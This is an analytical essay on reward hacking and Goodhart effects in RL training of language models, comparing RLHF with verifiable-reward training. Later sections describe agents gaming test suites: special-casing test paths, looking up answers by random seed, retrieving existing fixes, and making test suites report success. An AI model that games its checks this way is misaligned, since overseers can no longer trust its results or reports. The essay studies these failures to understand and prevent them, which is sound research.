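RLHF usually relies on a KL penalty instead of an explicit stopping rule. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when that penalty protects the true objective. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur under the reference model.

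A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Suppose scores under the reference model have a heavy tail. Pick a high threshold t and change the policy so that it scores above t with probability 10/t. This adds at least 10 or so to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

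(10/t) × ln[(10/t) / (reference model's probability of scoring above t)].

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL cost if the tail is 1/t³ (heavy) | KL cost if the tail is exp(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The same construction works for any target in place of 10, so some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no penalty. The output of such a policy resembles the reference model's nearly all the time. If V itself is light-tailed, its average under these policies ends up no higher than under the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They add that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training dynamics determine whether a run produces one of them.

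Their Theorem 4 is more reassuring. Suppose X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Then the expected true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero.

To find out which case real reward models resemble, the team scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and used one of the models to score 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, but one was ambiguous. The team also searched for strange token sequences with high scores. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence while raising the reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore does not obviously describe ordinary RLHF either.

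For a pass/fail verifier, neither theorem applies. The bad result needs rewards that can grow without limit, and no response can score above 1. Kwa and colleagues themselves list a bounded reward as a way to prevent it. But Theorem 4 fails as well, on three of its conditions:

- Correctness is at most 1, so V has an upper limit.
- The reward takes only two values, so its distribution is not continuous.
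- The error is 1 for an accepted error and 0 otherwise, while V is 1 only for a correct answer. The two are never 1 together. Independent variables would sometimes coincide, so X and V are dependent whenever the model writes both kinds of answer.

The actual outcome follows from the formula for the best penalised policy. Every accepted response earns the same reward, so their probabilities all rise by the same factor. If policy A is the reference model, correct answers therefore stay five times as common as accepted errors, and the hacked share stays at one sixth of accepted responses. Correctness rises from 0.5 to 0.67 at β = 1 and approaches 0.83 as β shrinks.

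When a verifier accepts every correct answer, a perfect optimiser with a KL penalty never lowers the probability of a correct answer on any prompt. If real training does lower it, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out, such as shared parameters, a limited number of rollouts, a missing KL penalty or a verifier that rejects some correct answers.

Some verifiable rewards vary in size rather than being pass/fail. For example, an agent that trades shares could be rewarded by its profit, which a program can check exactly, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping would bound the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it would also remove the agent's incentive to consider very large gains and losses.

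The independence condition deserves as much attention as the tails. In one of the paper's examples, V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Yet nearly all extremely high scores come from large errors on responses with V between −1 and 1, so the average of V stays bounded as the selected scores rise. The paper gives the limit of this average as zero, but it is 1, because a response with V near 1 needs the smallest error to reach a given score. The paper also suggests that dependence explains earlier experiments in which true performance fell as a policy optimised a small reward model.

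In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the tail of the error, the difference between the proxy and the goal, determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allowed the goal and the error to depend on each other. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a high proxy still raises the goal without limit. In a second example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large where the goal is small. Selecting for a high proxy then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the tail is somewhat lighter.

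When a verifier accepts wrong answers, its error is positive only where correctness is zero, as in the second example. But the error lacks the long tail that causes the collapse there.

### Correlation under the reference model

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones, because almost every proxy counts as hackable under it. In their view, designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective across familiar behaviour. For example, a city might use average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

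They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, which for a language model is the reference model. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if some policy with the maximum proxy return has a lower true return than the base policy.

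Verifiers pass the first test easily. Let g, h and n be the reference model's probabilities of a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the squared correlation is

r² = gn / [(1 − g)(g + h)].

This is positive whenever the model is sometimes right and sometimes rejected. For policy A, r is about 0.82. On a hard problem, where the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, r drops to 0.44.

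Whether a verifier is hackable depends on how many prompts have accepted errors. The verifier in the one-prompt example is hackable because a model that always writes the accepted error earns the maximum reward and is never right. If accepted errors exist for only 30% of prompts, every policy with the maximum reward is right on at least the other 70%. If the reference model is right half the time, the verifier is then not hackable by this definition, even though a fully trained model could be wrong on 30% of prompts.

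The reference model is also a very weak baseline on hard problems. If training took the hard case above from 1% correct to 2% correct and 90% accepted errors, the result would be close to useless, but it would not count as reward hacking because the model would still be correct more often than at the start.

The main theorem limits how far the true return can fall. Measure each return as its change from the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

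change in true return ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy return − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures the distance between policies. In the example, it is 1 less than the average ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, with the average taken over responses drawn from the new policy. The inequality holds for any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does.

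With A as the reference model, χ² is 1.78 for policy B. The theorem implies that correctness falls by at most 0.22, and it actually falls by 0.20. For the policy that the KL penalty approaches at small β, with probabilities of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, χ² is 0.67. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.21, and the actual gain is 0.33. B's extra reward comes from a response that A seldom writes, and χ² is very sensitive to added probability on such responses.

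The guarantee is of little use against rare exploits. If the reference model writes a certain accepted error once in a million responses and the trained model writes it 10% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, but χ² is about 10,000, which makes the lower bound too low to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a χ² penalty for this reason. An RLVR run with no penalty can end far outside the region where the correlation is informative.

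The theorem measures distance by the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, this is equivalent to measuring actions alone. For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in behaviour can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, yet it took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that penalties on action probabilities alone generally cannot give a guarantee like the one above. A coding agent that runs commands and edits files over hundreds of steps is more like the insulin controller than the chatbot.

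The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a toy gridworld and RLHF, and none used a pass/fail verifier. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training without a penalty ended with a lower true reward than the base policy's. The RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. Its score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best χ² penalty.

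### How much optimisation each result needs

Of the four, Karwowski and colleagues' account depends most directly on the amount of optimisation. The true return can start to fall only after the optimisation path, following the proxy, reaches a side of the polytope, and the risk grows with further optimisation. If RLVR optimises harder than RLHF, it is more likely to reach that stage. But the exact ties in a pass/fail reward remove the simplest reason for the true return to fall.

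Catastrophic Goodhart requires very little movement away from the reference model. The optimiser has to find extremely rare responses with extremely high scores, which depends more on how widely it searches than on how far it moves. Theorem 4 describes the opposite extreme, an exact optimum with a vanishing penalty. Recipes without a KL penalty come closer to that limit, but a pass/fail reward still violates the theorem's other conditions.

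Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality holds for every policy within its scope, regardless of how the policy was produced. But their test for a hackable proxy concerns only policies with the maximum proxy return, and a run that stalls at a pass rate of 80% may never get close to such a policy.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires only a choice between two policies, not an optimiser. Suppose a team has saved A and B as checkpoints from different runs and releases the one with the higher pass rate. It releases B, which has 30% correctness compared with A's 50%, so correctness falls without any further training. Choosing between checkpoints by reward-model score carries the same kind of risk.

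## How hard each kind of training optimises

Choosing the better-scoring of two saved checkpoints involves almost no optimisation, while the incomplete-proxy theorem assumes a robot that drives its proxy towards the highest feasible value. Training lies between the two, and if RLVR optimises harder than RLHF, RLVR is closer to what the theorem assumes. But there are several ways to measure how hard a run optimises, and the same run can be strong by one measure and weak by another.

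### Four measures of strength

The completeness of optimisation is the share of the maximum reward that a policy obtains. With a pass/fail verifier, this is the average pass rate. A learned reward model has no known maximum, so an RLHF team can see how much the reward has risen but not how much further it could rise.

The *KL distance* from the reference model is the quantity that a KL penalty limits.

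*Effort* is the number of updates and rollouts. Teams define a training step differently, so step counts need to be compared with care. A step in *DeepSeek-R1* is one update on 512 rollouts. In *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used RLVR recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a step collects 8,192 rollouts and makes 16 updates with them, so it involves as many updates and rollouts as 16 steps in *DeepSeek-R1*.

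*Search* is the ability to find high-scoring responses that the reference model almost never writes. It determines whether training finds a verifier's more obscure errors.

A method called best-of-n sampling shows how far these measures can come apart. A developer draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the highest. The method makes no updates, yet the policy it produces lies at a KL distance of

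ln n − (n − 1)/n

from the reference model. For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. That response is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws. Selection therefore multiplies the response's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this multiplier over selected responses, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

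This assumes that no two responses tie. With ties, the formula gives only an upper bound, and a pass/fail reward produces mostly ties. Suppose the reference model passes a quarter of the time. The best of 16 samples then passes 99% of the time, at a KL distance of 1.32 nats instead of the formula's 1.84. More samples add very little distance, because it cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. In general, the smallest KL distance at which a policy can always pass is ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's pass rate. That policy discards the failures and keeps the passing responses in their original proportions.

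Training can maximise a verifiable reward on a prompt without moving the policy far from the reference model. Even if the reference model passes only once in a thousand attempts, a KL divergence of 6.9 nats is enough. Training against a reward model has no comparable stopping point unless many responses share the top score.

### Overoptimisation in RLHF

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimising a policy against a learned reward moves it further from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

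Let d be the square root of the KL distance. The gain in gold score fitted two curves, in which a and b are constants that depend on the proxy:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The gain on the first curve returns to zero at four times the KL distance of its peak. The second declines more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL distance of its peak. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, and their gains lasted to greater KL distances.

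Nearly all of these reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given distance did not improve. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have done, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. These results suggest that a penalty affects how far along the curve a run goes, but not the curve's shape.

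Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance should not be used to compare different optimisation methods. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting any score, while a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour and add little distance. The two methods looked much more alike when their results were plotted against the proxy score instead. A policy five times larger did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

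They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and note a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, in which the proxy ignores something that matters. The resemblance is partial, because the fitted curves describe an average over prompts and do not model a scarce resource.

The pattern also appears outside reinforcement learning, in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second of the two curves also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

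How much distance can a reward model support before further movement stops helping? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the policy learns about them only through M comparisons. A policy at KL distance K can then gain at most

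σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. The first term in the brackets limits the gain from movement and the second limits the gain from data.

Best-of-n sampling comes close to the first limit. At 5.9 nats the bound is 3.4 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 normally distributed scores averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The second limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, for which the second term is at most 11.8 nats, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that it explained at least 97% of the variation in their results. Their model is highly simplified, so 11.8 nats is better read as a rough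 scale than as a safe limit for any real system.

These results explain why developers keep RLHF short. The clearest figure comes from DeepSeek-R1, where DeepSeek limited training on preference rewards to 400 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. That is about 200,000 rollouts if the batch size was the same as in the first stage. The algorithm could have run for much longer, so RLHF is a weak optimiser largely because developers choose to stop it early.

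### Run lengths and penalties in RLVR

RLVR runs are longer, and the penalty is small or missing. The figures for the last two runs in the table below come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a recipe called ScaleRL. The paper also describes ProRL, an earlier project by Liu and others on prolonged training.

| Run | Length | Rollouts | Tie to the reference model |
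|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, preference rewards (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 400 steps | About 200,000 | Most settings as in the first stage, where β was 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rule-based rewards (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 10,400 steps | 5.3 million | β = 0.001; new reference model every 400 steps |
| DAPO, 32B model (*DAPO*) | Half the steps of DeepSeek's run on the same model | 8,192 per step | No penalty |
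| ProRL, 1.5B model (Khatri and colleagues) | About 2,000 steps | Batches of 64 | KL penalty, with resets |
| ScaleRL, 8B model (Khatri and colleagues) | 7,400 steps | At least 5.7 million | No penalty |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the same company trained both models with similar settings. The rule-based run was 26 times as long.

DeepSeek's KL penalty can have done little to limit where the policy ended up. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.001, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the reference model's odds of passing, a number with 435 digits. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which removed the penalty for all earlier movement. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, each round would multiply the odds of passing by another factor of exp(1/β), so k rounds would have the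 same effect as one round with a coefficient of β/k. Over the 26 rounds in 10,400 steps, even a fairly strict β of 1 would let the odds grow by a factor of about 200 billion.

DeepSeek's engineers replace the reference model because a reasoning model can move a long way from where it began over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference would limit what it could explore. *DAPO* gives the same reason for removing the penalty altogether. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model for business use, builds on DAPO's recipe and also omits the penalty. The recipes Lambert describes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it too.

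Knowing that a training run was long or had no penalty is not enough to determine how far the policy moved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A policy that only replaced wrong answers with right ones could make that gain by moving an average distance of slightly less than 1 nat. The real policy surely moved much further, since its responses grew far longer, for example, and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.

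### How close the pass rate comes to its maximum

The fourth column of the table concerns what training permits. For complete optimisation, the question is what it achieves, and here Khatri and colleagues have the best data. They held out 1,000 maths problems and recorded the pass rate on them every 100 steps. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. A run achieves half of its possible gain when C equals C_mid, and B sets the curve's steepness. With B = 2, close to one of the values fitted for ScaleRL, a run achieves 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

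The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the extrapolation closely.

In a comparison of several published recipes on a model with 8 billion parameters, ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, a pass rate of 0.61 on held-out problems. If the fitted curve is right, 39% of attempts at those problems would still fail after unlimited training with the same training problems and settings. The pass rate on the training problems may be higher, but the fit gives no reason to think that long training alone takes a policy to the maximum.

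The ceiling depends heavily on engineering. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer responses and a larger model also raised it. These policies therefore stay below the maximum because they lack ability at hard maths, not because the training restrains them. If a verifier has a weakness that is easier to exploit than the problem is to solve, this lack of ability no longer keeps the policy below the maximum.

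A rising pass rate can also overstate how much a policy has improved. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, results on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept climbing. The answers the verifier accepted were presumably right, but the policy was improving at little besides the kind of problem it had trained on.

### Brakes in the training algorithm

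Many of the rollouts in a long run produce no learning, because a GRPO group in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails contributes nothing to the update. With 16 rollouts per group, a prompt that the policy passes 99% of the time yields all passes in 85% of groups, and a prompt that it passes once in a thousand attempts yields all failures in 98% of groups.

Training on a prompt weakens before its pass rate reaches 100%, which is evidence against complete optimisation. ScaleRL also permanently removes any prompt once the policy has passed it at least 90% of the time. Mistakes can persist for the same reason. If every rollout for a prompt passes with the same error that the verifier accepts, no advantage remains to push the policy towards a correct answer.

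When the model rarely passes a problem, most groups contain no passes and give no training signal from the reward, but GRPO strongly reinforces the occasional success. One pass among 16 rollouts receives an advantage of √15, or about +3.9, and each failure receives about −0.26. The pass receives the same advantage whether the response is correct or the verifier accepted it by mistake.

PPO and GRPO slow the policy's change between batches of rollouts by clipping the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability when the rollouts were drawn. This removes any incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual limit of 20%, in which a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the next batch, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Clipping therefore favours tokens that are already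 likely under the policy over unlikely ones.

Over many batches, though, the limit still allows large changes. If a token's probability rises by 20% per batch, it goes from 1% to 50% in 22 batches, and from one in a million to 50% in 72. With the higher limit of 28% that the ByteDance team adopted, the same increases take 16 and 54 batches. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, the clipping parameter was 10, which permits an elevenfold increase per batch. Getting a rare token to appear in the rollouts is harder than raising its probability once it does.

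Policies' outputs also tend to become less varied as training proceeds. In the ByteDance team's first GRPO runs, the rollouts for some prompts soon became nearly identical. Once a policy always produces the same output, sampling more rollouts adds no further search.

All of these limits on optimisation also reduce performance on legitimate problems, so developers work to remove them. The 32B model scored 30 points on AIME 2024 when trained with plain GRPO, and 50 with a higher clipping limit, extra sampling to replace the uninformative groups, and several changes to how the loss treats long responses. The extra sampling accounted for 8 of the 20 points gained. Evidence that an early RLVR recipe optimised inefficiently may therefore have little bearing on a later one.

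### Whether RLVR goes beyond the base model

The largest dispute about RLVR's strength is over whether its search finds answers that the base model could not. In 2025 Yue and others compared models before and after RLVR by Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. This suggested that RLVR makes a model better at producing answers it could already find, and may even cause the model to lose some of them.

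The theorems take their maximum over everything feasible. If RLVR only redistributes probability among responses that the base model writes fairly often, it cannot reach a verifier's rarest errors, and the relevant maximum is lower.

Researchers working on prolonged training concluded the opposite. Khatri and colleagues summarise ProRL as showing that about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks can uncover strategies beyond the base model's abilities, which would mean the earlier runs were too short.

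Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model for 200 steps, with 8,192 rollouts per step. Training most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics, but it sometimes raised both. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model seldom solved, training on mathematics raised the Qwen model's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

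The results are less contradictory than they seem, because Pass@1024 is very sensitive to changes in low success rates. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024. That chance is 10% if the success rate is one in ten thousand, and 95% if it is three in a thousand. Pass@1024 can therefore rise or fall considerably without the model gaining or losing any methods.

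Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from both the base and trained versions of the Qwen model, and sorted them by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question on average, 2.66 compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used a binary search.

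That 12.7% is weaker evidence of invention than it seems. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. And when a model that already uses binary search on many other problems first applies it to this one, the model has become more likely to combine things it knew, not invented a new strategy.

In the paper's theory, a policy selects a strategy and then carries it out. Under simplifying assumptions, training with a vanishingly small KL penalty keeps the strategies that work on a training prompt in their original proportions and removes the rest. For strategy selection, this is the same minimum-distance policy as in the best-of-n example, but training reaches it through gradual updates instead of by choosing among samples. Cheng and colleagues link this preservation of the base model's preferences to work by Shenfeld and others. With no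 penalty, the policy collapses onto the working strategies that were most likely at the start.

A tiny penalty and no penalty can give the same pass rate but different policies. Suppose two strategies pass, with starting probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05. A vanishing penalty keeps their ratio at four to one, and the policy ends 1.39 nats from the starting policy. Without a penalty, the second strategy disappears and the distance is 1.61 nats. Since an accepted error and a correct response receive the same reward, either one could survive.

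An error in a verifier is much more likely to show up during training if it works on many prompts than if it is specific to one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training went through its questions 1.6 times with 16 rollouts each time, or about 26 rollouts per question. If a wrong answer passes the verifier on only one question and has a one-in-a-thousand probability per rollout, the chance that it ever appears is about 2.5%. A trick that works everywhere, such as a command that makes any test suite report success, could appear in any of the run's 5.3 million rollouts. Even at a probability of one in a million, it should appear about five times.

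Many exploits are much more common than that. *The Verification Horizon* describes an automated review of coding rollouts from Qwen-Turbo, which found that the agent had retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of cases. At that rate, about half of all groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one example. RLVR doesn't need to go beyond the base model to learn such a behaviour, because it already occurs in the rollouts.

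### What remains when the penalty is gone

Training without a KL penalty still has limits. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's objective already discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows its drift from the original. In their experiments, this indirect effect led to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain. *Yuan3.0 Flash* had to strengthen this kind of limit because some token probabilities changed by abnormally large factors between one version of the policy and the next.

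Clipping, low learning rates and the need to find a response before reinforcing it all limit the speed of training. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model penalises each step more heavily as the policy moves further from its start, whereas clipping applies the same limit at any distance. A long enough run can therefore move the policy far from its start despite these speed limits. The total distance then depends on when the engineers stop and on whether the prompts still produce groups of responses with mixed results.

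A KL penalty can fail as a safeguard when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues argue that such penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF succeeds with imperfect rewards.

RLVR clearly optimises harder than RLHF, and its recipes let the policy move much further. This brings it closer to the theorem's assumption of complete optimisation, but whole training runs show that optimisation is still well short of complete. The fitted ceiling of 0.61 is not a maximum, and training on a prompt fades out as the policy masters it.

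The assumption fits much better on individual prompts. If the reference model sometimes writes a passing response, a long run can bring the pass rate on that prompt close to 1 with only a modest change in the policy. This also applies to wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and easy exploits appear first in rollouts. If the model can neither solve a problem nor cheat on it, RLVR may make no progress on that problem even after ten thousand steps.

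## What tests and graders leave unchecked

A long training run can bring the pass rate on a prompt close to 1, so the damage depends on what a passing response can still get wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns one kind of omission, in which the proxy leaves out an attribute that competes with it for a resource. A verifier such as a test suite may also cover too few inputs, omit qualities like security, or score the result but not how the agent obtained it. A bug may even cause it to misjudge what it does check.

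### Inputs that no test tries

The false Fibonacci program passes because no test calls fib(2). Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how common such gaps are in realistic software tasks. Many of the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent reads the report and writes a patch, and a set of tests decides whether the patch passes. Each task also has a *gold patch*, the reference fix. Rajan calls a patch an *exploit* if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the gold patch, and a task *hackable* if it accepts an exploit. (Skalse and colleagues use "hackable" for a pair of reward functions.)

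A language model acts as the attacker. It reads the bug report, the tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which it must not copy. It then proposes up to three patches. Rajan runs them against the tests, discards those that match the gold patch apart from trivial edits, and runs the rest alongside the gold patch on 6 to 12 additional inputs.

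| Attacker | Hackable tasks, out of 49 | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the bug report states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden (mean of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the gold patch only on unmentioned inputs may be a valid alternative. In R2E-Gym, a reinforcement learning task set, between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result were hackable. An earlier version of the audit put the SWE-bench rate at about 28.5%, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, repeats that figure. Rajan has since lowered the rate, because three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable passed only with the gold patch.

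The hackability rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when a better attacker faced the same tests. The rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, and a policy that becomes more capable during training may find errors it could not have found at the start. Improving the tests doesn't reliably prevent hacking. SWE-bench Pro V2 had 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100, even though its maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it. In Terminal-Bench-Science, however, an attacking agent hacked none of the 61 tasks it finished.

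These attackers were told to cheat, and the stronger results also required seeing the gold patch, which a policy in training would not see. To find out what agents submit when they are trying to solve the task, Rajan examined SWE-smith, a public collection of 5,016 trajectories. Its developers kept only trajectories whose patches passed the tests, then used them to fine-tune a coding model. Of 873 passing patches that were not copies of the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on a case that the task description covers.

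That figure is an upper bound on wrong fixes. More than half of the differences were harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting, and a reviewing model judged only 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Including a second model's verdicts gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the labels. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym trajectories and 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The hacked share in such data is therefore probably small, at several per cent, but these figures don't measure the effect of repeatedly rewarding wrong patches during training.

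As in the Fibonacci task, untested inputs can count as unmentioned attributes without competing with the tested ones. They compete only when a general solution takes more effort than one that fits the tests. One wrong patch in SWE-smith makes an exception for the exact path used in the test. Another checks for the tests' random seeds and returns answers from a table. For tasks like these, the special case may well be easier to find than the general method.

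On other tasks, the correct fix is the easy one. When Rajan hid the gold patch from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and asked for patches that pass without solving the problem, 28 of the 91 passing patches were still the gold patch. Rajan's explanation is that "when a fix is small, the shortest test-passing patch is the fix", although the model may also have memorised some of these well-known fixes. Missing inputs therefore match the theorem on some tasks but not others, and a count of hackable tasks doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of task.

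### Qualities that no test measures

Security fits the definition of an unmentioned attribute much better, because two programs can return the same results on every ordinary input even if only one resists an attacker.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 186 feature requests from open-source projects. In each case, a human programmer had introduced a vulnerability when adding the feature, and the project had later fixed it. The researchers gave coding agents a description of each feature that didn't mention security, then ran functional and security tests on their patches. The best combination of agent and model passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. A reward based only on the functional tests would have been the same for every passing solution, secure or not. The share of insecure solutions would presumably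 be lower on ordinary tasks, since these were all features that a human had already implemented insecurely.

The theorem also requires security to compete with passing the tests. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents hints about the likely vulnerability, the code became more secure but functional correctness fell by about 7 percentage points. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model aiming for security may remove logic that the task needs, which could explain the drop. This is evidence of a trade-off at a fixed level of ability, but it does not show that training on functional tests would reduce security below its starting level.

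Another experiment suggests that missing checks can often be added without giving up others. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote network software, including a DNS resolver, the program that looks up the address of a website. The models could run five to eight functional tests per program, none of which contained an attack. One standard defence randomises the capital letters in each query and rejects replies that do not copy them, which makes forged replies harder to produce. When asked what a resolver should check, 13 of 14 models named this defence, yet all 42 resolvers lacked it because neither the specification nor the tests required it. Adding the requirement to the specification cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 34% and changed no other security check.

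Reinforcement learning on functional tests would not reward such a defence. It would remove the defence in the way the theorem describes only if including it made the tests harder to pass.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of real projects to review 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. METR had them give one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch failed at its core function, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two reasons suggest that the tests missed some inputs, and the third concerns quality, which the tests never measured. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would, so the result is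 better evidence about the tests than about the limits of the models.

*Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, gives a fuller list of what a maintainer wants. Besides correctness, its benchmark grades the quality of the patch's own tests, its style, its fit with the project's standards and whether it changes only what it should. Work on several of these could plausibly take effort away from getting the tests to pass, especially when the agent's tokens are limited.

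### How the agent got there

A verifier that checks only the outcome also misses problems with how the agent reached it. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of an agent that downloads a known fix. The downloaded patch may be correct on every input, so further tests of the program could not reveal the problem, as they could a bug that the existing tests miss.

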